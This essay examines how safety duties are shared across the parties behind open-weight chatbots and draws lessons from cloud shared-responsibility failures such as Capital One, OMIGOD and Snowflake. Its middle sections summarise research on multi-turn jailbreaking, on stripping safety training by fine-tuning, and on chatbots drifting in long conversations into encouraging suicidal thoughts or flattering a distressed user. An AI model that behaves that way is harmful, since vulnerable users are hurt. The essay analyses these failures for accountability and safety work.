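# Who Is Responsible for Conversational Safety in Products Built on Open-Weight AI Models

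## Open-weight models, long conversations and what it means to be responsible

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A chatbot built on such a model is usually the work of several organisations. One trained the model, another adapted it, others supplied the filters and servers, and another released the app under its own brand. If the chatbot treats someone badly over a long conversation, each organisation can blame another. Cloud providers have faced a similar problem with security for years, and they responded by publishing which tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. Whether conversational safety can be divided in the same way depends on what each party can see and change, and on what people mean by "responsible".

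### What a download hands over

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The developer sets the weights by training the model on huge amounts of text, then training it further to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. Because the effects of this safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, anyone who has the file can remove them with more training.

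Customers of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and get text back. With an open-weight model, they have their own copy of the weights, which they can run without telling the developer, train further and share. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences.

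A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. A closed provider can fix a fault for all its customers at once, but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt its update. Products built on the old version go on working as before. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the developer can still halt further downloads and try to make the faulty model obsolete by offering a safer one.

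Open-weight models are now a reasonable substitute for closed ones. Hedlin lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable ones. Hedlin also cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### The parties in the stack

The stack is the set of components that produce a chatbot's replies, from the weights to the user interface. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which a coalition of companies and civil society groups expanded in 2024 to cover open models, maps a long chain of actors, including chip makers, data suppliers and app stores. Six parties directly affect what happens in a conversation.

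The base model developer trains the model and publishes its weights. It chooses the training data, decides what the model should refuse, tests the result and writes the documentation. It can change almost anything about the model before release, but afterwards it can change only the next version, and it sees none of the conversations users have with other companies' products.

A fine-tuner trains the published model further, perhaps on medical texts or examples of supportive conversation, and uses or redistributes the result. One of Partnership on AI's examples is Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama. The fine-tuner sees its own data and tests, and it can strengthen or weaken the safety training it inherited. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to undo current protections of this kind. Fine-tuning may also weaken them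 by accident. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that safety declined more steeply over successive turns in models specialised for medicine. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the steeper decline is a side effect of specialisation.

Guardrail vendors sell or give away software, usually a classifier, that runs outside the main model and checks messages, then blocks, rewrites or flags them. The vendor decides which categories of harm the classifier checks for. Depending on how the customer connects it, the classifier receives a single message, the last few, or the whole exchange. If the customer runs the classifier on its own machines, the vendor sees nothing. Because a guardrail is separate from the model's weights, anyone who controls the application can switch it off.

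"Host" can mean a distribution platform, which offers weights for download, or an inference host, which runs the model on its servers and sells access. A distribution platform sees the files and their documentation, and can remove them. Language models typically keep no memory between requests, so the application sends the inference host the whole conversation so far with each new message. Whether the host may read or store that text depends on contract and privacy law. The inference host can also add its own filters or cut a customer off.

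The application builder chooses the model, the guardrail and the host and combines them into a product. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and decides how long a chat may run and what the app remembers from earlier conversations. It is the only supplier that can see the full conversation together with the user's account. With open weights, it can also retrain the model if it has the skill and money, which small firms often lack.

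Users see little besides the replies, and most could not name the model they are talking to. They can change what they write or end the conversation.

One organisation may fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, runs the classifiers and owns the app, so it could announce a change that involves all three. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one. In an open-weight stack, the same feature would need a model that uses such notes well, software that writes them and an application that stores them, possibly from three companies that have had no contact with each other.

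### Safety over a whole conversation

Multi-turn safety means that a system stays within its safety limits over a whole conversation, not just in one reply. A reply that would be safe on its own can be unsafe in a conversation because the meaning of a message depends on what came before it. According to OpenAI, a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

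Such a failure can have two causes. One is deliberate manipulation, in which the user wants something the rules forbid and works towards it over many messages by rephrasing, adding context and building on partial concessions. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, simulated such a user by giving a second copy of the model under test a fixed harmful goal to pursue for about fifty rounds. The three open-weight models they tested answered safely nearly every time at the start and far less often by the end.

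The other is gradual decline in an ordinary conversation, with no attacker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the internal activity of three open-weight models to see how far each moved from the helpful character its developer had trained into it. Coding and how-to questions kept the models in character, while emotional disclosures from vulnerable users moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

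Experiments separate decline in ordinary conversation from failure under deliberate pressure less cleanly than the definitions do. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote fifty virtual patient profiles and had each patient talk to three commercial models in two ways. In the first, the patient followed a script that grew slowly more demanding whatever the model replied. In the second, the patient looked for weak spots in each reply and pressed on them. The models overstepped about equally often in both, but roughly twice as fast under targeted pressure. However, even the scripted patients were meant to steer the models towards a breach, so both versions were stress tests. OpenAI's own admission is better evidence that decline also happens with people who are not testing the model, but it includes no figures.

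This difference matters a good deal for responsibility because a manipulator carries some of the blame. Suppliers can fairly say that a manipulator broke their terms, but not that a distressed person who keeps talking did.

Testers usually report failures as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which a model produced output that its rules forbid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In one published comparison, one method of attack had 392 tries at each forbidden request and the other had one. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of working each time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent. The rate also depends on the judge that decides whether an output is forbidden, which is usually another model and makes mistakes.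 In the paper's worked example, two systems that both actually fail half the time score 60 and 46 per cent, only because the judge makes different errors on each.

The same arithmetic applies inside a long conversation. A model with a constant 1 per cent chance of a bad reply has about a one in three chance of at least one failure over 40 replies. The share of conversations that contain a failure therefore can't show whether the model gets worse as a conversation goes on. That requires measuring how safe the later replies are, such as the fortieth. Salmani and Lewis report safety at each depth of the conversation, while Cheng and colleagues stop at the first breach and record when it came. An attack success rate also covers only attacks, so an app could score very well on it while its conversations with unhappy, well-meaning users gradually go wrong.

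### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four meanings of "A is responsible for O": A caused O, A has a role with duties concerning O, A is legally liable for O, or A is morally responsible for it. Causation does little to distinguish the suppliers in a stack, because nearly all of them meet the paper's test for a cause, which is any necessary element in a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The idea of a role covers two things that should be kept separate, so setting causation aside and splitting role in two again gives four senses.

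The first is doing the task. Someone runs the tests, tunes the filter or reads the flagged conversations.

Being accountable means answering for whether the task gets done. In the RACI chart that project managers use, as described by the Project Management Institute (PMI, 2026), several people may do the work but a single person "owns the outcome and answers for it". (Philosophers often use "accountable" for someone who deserves blame, as Porter and colleagues do, but the managers' sense is the useful one here.) Guidance for AI often doesn't name a single accountable party. For safety measures tailored to a particular use, Partnership on AI names both fine-tuners and application builders, but does not say which of them answers if neither acts.

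Legal liability means that a court can impose a penalty or order compensation. In negligence, the most common route in English-speaking countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. A party can also be liable without having done anything wrong. An employer, for example, may have to pay for an employee's negligence. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that this kind of responsibility does not require a party to have helped cause the harm.

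According to Porter and colleagues, a party is morally to blame for a result only if the party was a cause of it, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others.

The four senses of responsibility can each apply to a different party. Suppose a hotel cleaner adds chemicals to the swimming pool from a drum with the wrong label, and a guest falls ill. The cleaner did the task as instructed. The hotel's facilities manager, who was at home, is accountable for safe water. The chemical supplier may have to pay, because one of its clerks noticed the wrong label and shipped the drum anyway. The clerk is the one to blame. Anyone who asks who was responsible for the pool therefore needs to say which sense they mean.

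Confusing the different senses of responsibility can put too much liability on one person. When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. Porter and colleagues call a person in that position a "liability sink", because the human closest to the harm and easiest to sue absorbs liability that others upstream should share. A small application builder is in a somewhat similar position, although, unlike the safety driver, it chose to launch the product.

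### The wellbeing app

A hypothetical company with a few employees offers a wellbeing chat app where people write about stress, sleep and loneliness. The company has never trained a model. It uses an open base model that a third party fine-tuned for warm, supportive conversation, a guardrail bought from a vendor and a rented inference host. The company itself wrote the standing instructions, built the interface and decided to offer the app to people who may be unwell.

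A user whose marriage has just ended starts writing to the app one night, and they exchange about 80 messages, half of them from the app. At first the app responds seriously to her distress, asks whether she is safe and suggests her doctor or a helpline. By the middle of the conversation, these suggestions are less frequent. Later, the app tells her that things will work out, agrees that her friends have let her down, and invites her to come back whenever she cannot sleep. Cheng and colleagues recorded over-confident reassurance like this more often than any other failure, and much more often than direct medical advice. The user is not trying to trick anyone, and the guardrail checks the messages without flagging any. A reviewer would probably pass any single reply, but would be worried after reading all of them in order.

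Each supplier can defend its conduct. The base model developer tested a model that the fine-tuner then altered. The fine-tuner published a model but did not deploy it to anyone in distress. The guardrail vendor's classifier checked for the harms on its list. The host kept the servers running and had promised not to read the traffic. The company deploying the product could have read the whole conversation, but it had bought a guardrail because it had nobody to do so. Liability requires an injury, but whose job it was to monitor the conversation does not depend on whether the user comes to harm that night.

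*What's my role?* lists three ways in which duties go wrong: nobody has them, two parties have the same one, or somebody fails to pass on what others need to know. Here, everyone may have assumed that someone else was following the conversation as a whole. The vendor and the company may both have concentrated on single messages, which are easier to check, and duplicated each other's work. Or the fine-tuner may have noticed that its model became less safe in long chats and left that out of the documentation. Each explanation puts the fault with different parties, and nobody could tell from the transcript alone which is right.

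## How cloud providers and customers divide security

The companies behind the wellbeing app had no agreed list of duties like the ones cloud providers publish for security. A business that runs its own computers has to secure everything itself, from the server room lock to staff passwords. When it rents computers from a cloud provider, the provider takes over part of that work, and both sides need to know which part. The published division is usually called the shared responsibility model.

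### From the hypervisor to "of" and "in"

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was using the idea of shared responsibility by May 2011. *Visão geral do processo de segurança* (2011), the Portuguese edition of AWS's security paper, has a section on the "shared responsibility environment", and the division it describes has barely changed since. AWS secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits each physical computer into several virtual machines. The customer is responsible for its applications, the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies, and the operating system inside its own virtual machine, including security patches. Barr's *Updated*, an undated post on the AWS blog, lists shared responsibility among the additions to the paper's fourth version, so the earliest editions apparently lacked it.

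C.J. Moses, a senior AWS security officer, described the division more briefly at a conference in October 2011. According to Route Fifty's *How NASA lab, Amazon share security responsibilities in the cloud* (2011), Moses said that "everything from the hypervisor down is my problem" and that everything above it was the customer's. The hypervisor is the software that creates and runs the virtual machines. Khawaja Shams of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran Mars rover software on AWS, accepted this division and said it helped the laboratory concentrate on its own duties. It also gave the laboratory control above the hypervisor, where it could switch off services, encrypt its files and track its data.

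Dividing responsibility at the hypervisor suits a company that rents out virtual machines, but it fits less well when the provider also runs the operating system or a database for the customer. AWS's current web page, *Shared Responsibility Model*, uses a more general division in which AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. This wording can describe any service, but who does a particular task depends on which kind of service the customer is buying.

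### Where the line falls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three kinds of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing power, storage and networks, and installs its own operating system and software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer brings an application and the provider supplies the environment that runs it. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based email.

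The *PCI SSC Cloud Computing Guidelines* (2018), published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, gives an example of how control shifts between the three cloud service models.

| Area of security | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Shared |
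| Platform | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Infrastructure | Shared | Provider | Provider |
| Physical premises | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The Council warns that real services may not match the example, because providers use the same three names for different divisions of work.

Operating system patching shows how the division of responsibility between provider and customer shifts. Patches fix software flaws, and attackers look for machines that haven't been patched. In its own data centre, a company does all the patching because, in Microsoft's version of the shared responsibility model, the customer there owns "the whole stack".

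On Amazon EC2, an IaaS product that rents out virtual machines, AWS patches the operating system on the physical computer, and the customer patches the one inside the virtual machine. AWS has good reason not to patch the customer's system, because an update can break the software running on it and, according to AWS, customers do not tell the company how they have configured their machines.

On a managed platform, the provider usually handles patching. AWS's *Overview of Security Processes* (2016) lists several products, including the database service Amazon RDS, for which AWS patches both the operating system and the database. But the customer's choices can make patching the customer's job again. Under the *Cloud.gov Shared Responsibility Model*, Cloud.gov, a hosting platform that the US General Services Administration runs for federal agencies, patches the operating system for agencies that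 use its standard set-up. An agency that brings its own container, a package holding an application and the system files it needs, must update the operating system itself. Even with the standard set-up, agencies have to rebuild and restart their applications at least monthly to receive security updates, so an application can remain exposed after the platform has prepared a fix.

With software as a service (SaaS), the provider patches the operating system on its servers, which the customer can't access, but the customer still manages the accounts. In Esri's *ArcGIS Online FedRAMP Moderate Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM) Worksheet*, which covers an online mapping product, the customer's tasks include setting up users and replacing default login credentials before the product goes live. Microsoft also holds customers responsible for the devices people use to reach the service, so a company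 that has moved everything to SaaS still has to patch its laptops.

### What makes the line hold

The diagram on a provider's website shows who does which task, but it is not binding. The contract determines what the provider owes if it fails to do its part. AWS, for example, stated at the front of its 2016 paper that the paper was not part of any agreement with customers, and that separate agreements governed its liabilities to them.

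The PCI Security Standards Council wants cloud customers and providers to agree in writing on who handles each security requirement. In its example of what can go wrong without such an agreement, a customer may assume that the provider patches the entire environment, while the provider patches only the underlying infrastructure and assumes that the customer does the rest. The operating system would then go unpatched, even though both could be acting in good faith.

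A regulated customer, such as a hospital or government agency, has to show that its whole system meets a list of security controls, which are specific safeguards such as restricted entry to the server room. A contract with the cloud provider isn't enough to prove this. The customer cannot demonstrate the controls that the provider operates, so it "inherits" them, meaning it relies on the provider's evidence. *Cloud.gov Compliance & Controls* puts the inherited share at over 60 per cent of the controls in NIST's standard catalogue. This figure counts controls and doesn't measure how much work the agency avoids.

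Under FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, a provider can inherit a security control from an underlying service only if FedRAMP has authorised that service. Otherwise, the provider remains fully responsible for the control, even though another organisation may be doing the work.

Customers cannot inspect a cloud provider's premises, so inheriting its security controls depends on independent audits. AWS told customers in 2016 that they could not visit its data centres and offered reports from outside auditors instead. FedRAMP requires an independent assessor to confirm that customers can inherit the controls a provider offers them. An audit covers only what the auditor examined, so the PCI Security Standards Council advises customers to check that it included the services and locations they use.

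A customer responsibility matrix divides security responsibilities by individual task. According to *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2022), the matrix for Cloud.gov's website publishing service marks each security control as the platform's, the customer's or shared, and shows which controls a customer can inherit in full or in part.

Google Cloud's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Shared Responsibility Matrix* (2025) does the same for the payment-card rules. Requirement 6.3.3 covers security patches and sets a one-month deadline for critical ones. The main entries in its row are below. "VM" means virtual machine, and "GCP" means Google Cloud Platform.

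| Requirement | Customer, for computing | Customer, for networking and for storage | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3.3 | "Customers are responsible for managing the security patches of their VM instances" | "Not Applicable" | "Google is responsible for protecting the systems and infrastructure underlying GCP" |

Google's matrix assigns the patching requirement to both Google and the customer, but each patches different machines. An independent assessor has checked Google's part. Google Cloud also specifies that it does not perform any requirement missing from the matrix, so a customer who has read the matrix has no excuse for assuming that it does.

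Whatever security tasks a provider takes on, the PCI Security Standards Council gives the customer "final responsibility" for the security of its cardholder data and expects it to keep monitoring the provider's compliance. The customer keeps this responsibility even when there are several providers in a chain. For example, Cloud.gov runs on AWS, so an agency using it depends on both. The Council says that a customer who has a contract only with the provider at the top of such a chain relies on that provider to manage the others.

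### What the arrangement presupposes

Providers and customers can divide security in this way because five conditions usually hold in the cloud.

1. The tasks can be separated. AWS can patch the physical computer and a customer can patch its virtual machine without working together, and someone can check either job on its own. Responding to a security incident is harder to divide. Google Cloud acknowledges that the boundary there is unclear and that many investigations need both sides.

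2. Each party controls what it has to secure. The customer can change the operating system it installed, and the provider can change the hypervisor. Where a provider operates a firewall for a customer, the customer may still have to decide what the firewall lets through, so control can mean giving instructions as well as making the change.

3. Each party can see enough to do its part. Neither sees everything. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* describes customers who cannot examine a tool's underlying security and providers who cannot tell how safely customers are using it. Audit reports make up for some of what the customer can't see. The provider can secure its own layers without knowing what the customer has built on them.

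4. The provider can repair or withdraw what it supplies. AWS runs the infrastructure itself. In its 2011 paper it described introducing changes in stages, starting where they would do least damage, with a documented way to reverse them. When it repairs the hypervisor, customers do not have to download anything.

5. A contract links the parties, directly or through a chain. Each customer knows whom it is paying and for what, and the provider knows who its customers are and can notify them or stop serving them.

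A contract that makes a provider responsible for a layer is of little use if the provider can't change that layer. The provider also needs a way to learn when something is wrong with it.

### The case against the diagram, and "shared fate"

The main criticism of the shared responsibility model is that it leaves the difficult work to the customer. Securing data centres is an enormous job, but the provider employs specialists who do it the same way for everybody. The customer has to choose settings for services that keep changing, and decide which of its staff may open which files. A small company may have nobody who understands the options. If something then goes wrong, the provider can cite the model to show that the customer was responsible.

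For example, Dark Reading reports that customers are often unsure who is responsible for adjusting default settings, and that those who know they can change a setting may not know what to change it to. The article argues that giving customers even more to do will not solve this.

This division of security has a reasonable defence. Some customers, like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, want the control and have the engineers to use it, and others can move much of the work to the provider by choosing a managed service. But the defence is weaker for decisions that stay with the customer under every kind of service, such as who gets access to its data.

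Google Cloud accepts much of the criticism, writing that shared responsibility "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". Its alternative is "shared fate", a phrase already in use when *Evolution of Cloud Security* (Cano, 2021) described a discussion with a Google Cloud executive. Under this model, the provider is supposed to help customers do their part well, above all by giving them a safe configuration to start from. Google supplies "blueprints", code that sets up a system with the recommended protections on, and keeps many of them up to date. It also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, and customers can send them data about their security when asking for a quote.

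Google Cloud argues for the change partly by claiming that misconfiguration directly causes most cloud breaches. It cites a list of threats from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that ranks misconfiguration third, but a ranking can't show that one threat causes most breaches. Google Cloud also gives no figures showing that customers who use its blueprints suffer fewer breaches.

Google Cloud's "shared fate" model shares less than its name suggests. Its trust centre pages tell customers, "We are not delineators of where our responsibility ends and where yours begins." Yet its 2025 payment-card matrix draws that boundary row by row and makes customers solely responsible for complying with the requirements on their side. The cover offered through the insurance partnership comes from an insurer, so Google does not share a customer's loss. Safe defaults still answer the criticism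 better than another diagram would, because they protect customers who never open the settings page. They also let the provider do a difficult job once for thousands of customers, although each customer remains accountable for the result.

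## Where the cloud division failed, and what carries over to open weights

Cloud providers have divided security with their customers in this way since at least 2011, and the arrangement has failed in several ways. In each of the five cases below, the provider eventually changed its own product, even where the task had been the customer's. An open-weight developer often cannot do the same, so the repairs matter here as much as the failures.

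### Amazon's public storage buckets

Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. AWS secures the service, and the customer decides who may open each bucket. New buckets have always been private, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, a blog post about S3's default settings. But many customers opened theirs to the whole internet by mistake.

Fortune (2018) reports that the consulting firm Accenture exposed more than 137 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords. In August 2018, a researcher found that Spyfone, which markets surveillance software to parents, had left a storage bucket open. The bucket held several terabytes of photos, along with other personal data from the people Spyfone's customers were monitoring.

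Under the published division, these were the customers' mistakes. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* agrees that the problem was "not Amazon's fault", but also reports that Amazon's warnings did little good. In November 2017, Amazon added tools for checking permissions, labeled public buckets and moved them to the top of the customer's list, but customers continued to expose data.

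In 2018 AWS went beyond warning customers and introduced Block Public Access, an optional setting that rejects any attempt to make a bucket public. Since April 2023 the setting has been on by default for every new bucket, including those that customers create through software, so anyone who wants a public bucket has to turn it off first. AWS left existing buckets as they were.

### Capital One and the credential service

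Capital One, an American bank, rented virtual machines from AWS, so the bank was responsible for its own firewall and for deciding what each machine could access. AWS supplied the instance metadata service, which issues temporary credentials that programs on a virtual machine can use to reach other services, such as storage, so that developers don't have to write permanent passwords into their code. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that only software running on the machine can reach the metadata service.

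In 2019 an attacker got round that restriction through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. The attacker used server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means getting a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf. Permissions that were probably broader than the bank had intended then allowed the attacker to take the data of about 100 million customers and applicants in the United States and six million in Canada.

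US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, argues that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness and therefore "shares some responsibility" for the theft. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*, their main evidence was that Google had built in mandatory protection against such attacks in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that a researcher had prominently demonstrated the problem on AWS in 2014.

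An AWS spokesperson called the senators' letter "baseless". Stephen Schmidt, AWS's chief security officer, had already told Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He said that the bank's firewall let the attacker in, the bank's permissions made things worse, and SSRF was only one of several ways to reach the data from there. Schmidt may be right that the attacker would have found another way, but the attacker used SSRF, and two competitors had already closed that route.

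The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. According to the OCC (2020), the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud and had been slow to correct the deficiencies. Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that the bank's internal audit had also missed "numerous weaknesses". The fine is weak evidence about Amazon's share of the blame, because the OCC regulates banks.

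AWS released a second version of the metadata service on 19 November 2019. A program must first send a special kind of request to obtain a token, then include that token in every later request, according to PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services*. An attacker who can make a server send one simple request usually can't make it complete both steps, so forgery is much harder.

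The new version was optional. AWS's *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019) told customers they could configure their machines to require it. In its announcement, quoted in inks' *Defense in depth against SSRF vulnerabilities with the EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019), Amazon called the old version "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it. Customers were slow to switch, according to Datadog Security Labs. Four years later, in November 2023, InfoQ reported that new types of machine would come with only the second version enabled, though customers could still turn the first one back on.

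### OMIGOD

A business that rents a Linux virtual machine from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is responsible for the software inside it. In 2021 this included Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), an open-source management tool that most customers had never heard of. Wiz's *“Secret” Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021) describes how Azure installed OMI, without telling the customer, whenever the customer switched on certain services, such as log collection. OMI ran with full control of the machine.

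Wiz, a company that sells cloud security products, found four flaws in OMI and named them OMIGOD. The most serious flaw affected machines that accepted OMI commands over the network. OMI rejected a wrong password, but if a request left out the login information, the sender gained full control of the machine. In a small sample of Azure customers, Wiz found that over 65 per cent were at risk without knowing it. Most of the services that installed OMI did not open it to the network, so fewer customers would have been exposed to the most serious flaw.

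Microsoft released a corrected version on 14 September 2021. Wiz reported that the first installation instructions did not work and that Azure was still putting the vulnerable version on new machines a day later. Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021) told customers that they "must update vulnerable extensions". CISA's *Microsoft Releases Security Update for Azure Linux Open Management Infrastructure* (2021) passed this instruction on to American organisations. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Azure users will have to patch these worrying security flaws* reported that Microsoft would update six of the affected services itself and leave seven to users.

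Attackers were trying to take over unpatched machines within three days of the release. Microsoft then widened its automatic updates and completed them by the end of the month, although some machines still needed manual work.

Security executives disagreed about who should have secured OMI. Archie Agarwal of ThreatModeler told Data Center Knowledge that a provider is "wholly responsible" for software it installs when a customer enables a feature. Tyler Shields of JupiterOne agreed that providers should fix such problems, but said a business is responsible for the code it runs "no matter what".

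The same question came up in June 2022, when Microsoft fixed another OMI flaw and again asked customers to install the update by hand. Wiz's *Securing Azure middleware agents with new auto-patching capabilities* reports that few customers in a sample of large organisations had done so, and argues that the shared responsibility model does not clearly assign responsibility for this kind of software. Microsoft later offered automatic updates for three of the programs that depend on OMI, but customers had to opt in.

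### The stolen Microsoft key

Microsoft runs Exchange Online, its email service, as finished software, so Microsoft is responsible for securing the login system. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included people from industry.

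The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They could use it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to get into business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021, but it stopped replacing keys after doing so by hand contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that old keys were still active. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

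The Board blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft" and judged the company's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for six months.

A customer, the US State Department, discovered the intrusion. The department had bought Microsoft's premium licence, which included a log of mailbox access. Its security team had written a rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries in the log. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June, and the department contacted Microsoft that day.

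The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft notified it a week later and switched on the better logging, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft had not collected earlier records for customers on the cheaper licence, so Commerce could not fully assess what the hackers had done. British investigators had the same difficulty and could not check what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

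Buying the log would not have been enough for most victims. The Board heard that few organisations studied it closely and that small ones would struggle to do so, whereas the State Department's team had three years' experience investigating unusual mailbox access.

According to the Board, Microsoft charged extra for detailed logs "until recently", and some other providers still did. The Board wanted this to stop. It recommended that, at a minimum, any access to a customer's business data, including by the provider, create a log entry that the customer can read for free for at least six months. It also asked providers to take accountability for their customers' security outcomes, which goes well beyond the division of responsibility that AWS and others publish.

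### Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies. Its customers managed their own users and could decide whether to require multi-factor login, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password. In 2024, criminals logged in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords.

Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, investigated and found, according to TechTarget, that the affected accounts did not require multi-factor login, that many of the passwords were up to four years old, and that the customers had not restricted logins to trusted locations. Mandiant and Snowflake warned roughly 165 organisations. In August 2026 one of the hackers, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, which does not name Snowflake, reports that 100 million or more individuals were affected.

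Mandiant traced every incident it handled to stolen customer credentials and found no evidence of a breach at Snowflake itself, according to a passage reproduced by ETDA, a Thai government agency. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* likewise attributed the thefts to customers who had not protected their credentials. Snowflake nevertheless made multi-factor login the default for people using accounts created from October 2024 onward.

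Many people whose data was stolen have sued both Snowflake and its customers. A judicial panel sent the cases to one federal judge in Montana and declined to split them up by customer. According to teiss, the panel treated Snowflake's own security practices as a core issue. In October 2025 the judge refused several requests to dismiss negligence and other claims or send them to arbitration. Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the lending platform LendingTree are among the companies that must keep defending themselves (Grande, 2025, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*).

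In December 2025, at the request of both sides, the court dismissed the claims against Snowflake by people affected through the retailer Advance Auto Parts (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). An appeals court has ruled that LendingTree cannot force its users into arbitration, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. Snowflake and Ticketmaster had not settled the remaining claims by April 2026, according to National Case Alert, a site that recruits claimants. Neither ruling decides whether Snowflake was negligent.

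### What went wrong more than once

Customers often didn't switch on protections that were off by default. This was true of the second metadata service and of multi-factor login at Snowflake, and probably of Block Public Access too, or AWS would have had little reason to make it the default. S3 buckets did start out private, but customers could too easily undo that setting. AWS took about four years or more to make each of its two protections standard after first offering it, and customers with older buckets or machines still had to make the change themselves.

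OMIGOD had a different cause. Customers were unlikely to patch a program they did not know they had. By the time Microsoft promised to notify those affected and published a script for finding vulnerable machines, attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws, SecurityWeek reported. A more recent example involves three parties. In 2025, thieves took data from customers of Salesforce, a business software company, through a connected product called Salesloft Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the thieves had also compromised Drift's connections to other services, and told Drift's customers to treat every access token connected to it as compromised. Each customer therefore had to work out what Drift could reach.

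In the Microsoft case, responsibility for the login system was clear, but Microsoft failed to notice the intrusion, and most customers could not have noticed it with the logs they had. One party can hardly check another's work without records, and logging turned on after an incident is too late to record it.

Finally, some faults did serious damage only in combination. Without the second flaw, the stolen Microsoft key would have reached only consumer accounts. At Capital One, the bank was responsible for the firewall and permissions and AWS for the metadata service, so each could blame the other's part. A responsibility matrix that lists controls one by one can assign all three correctly and still leave nobody responsible for checking how they interact. Snowflake's customers also lacked several protections at once, but they were responsible for turning on all of them.

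### Were these just customer mistakes?

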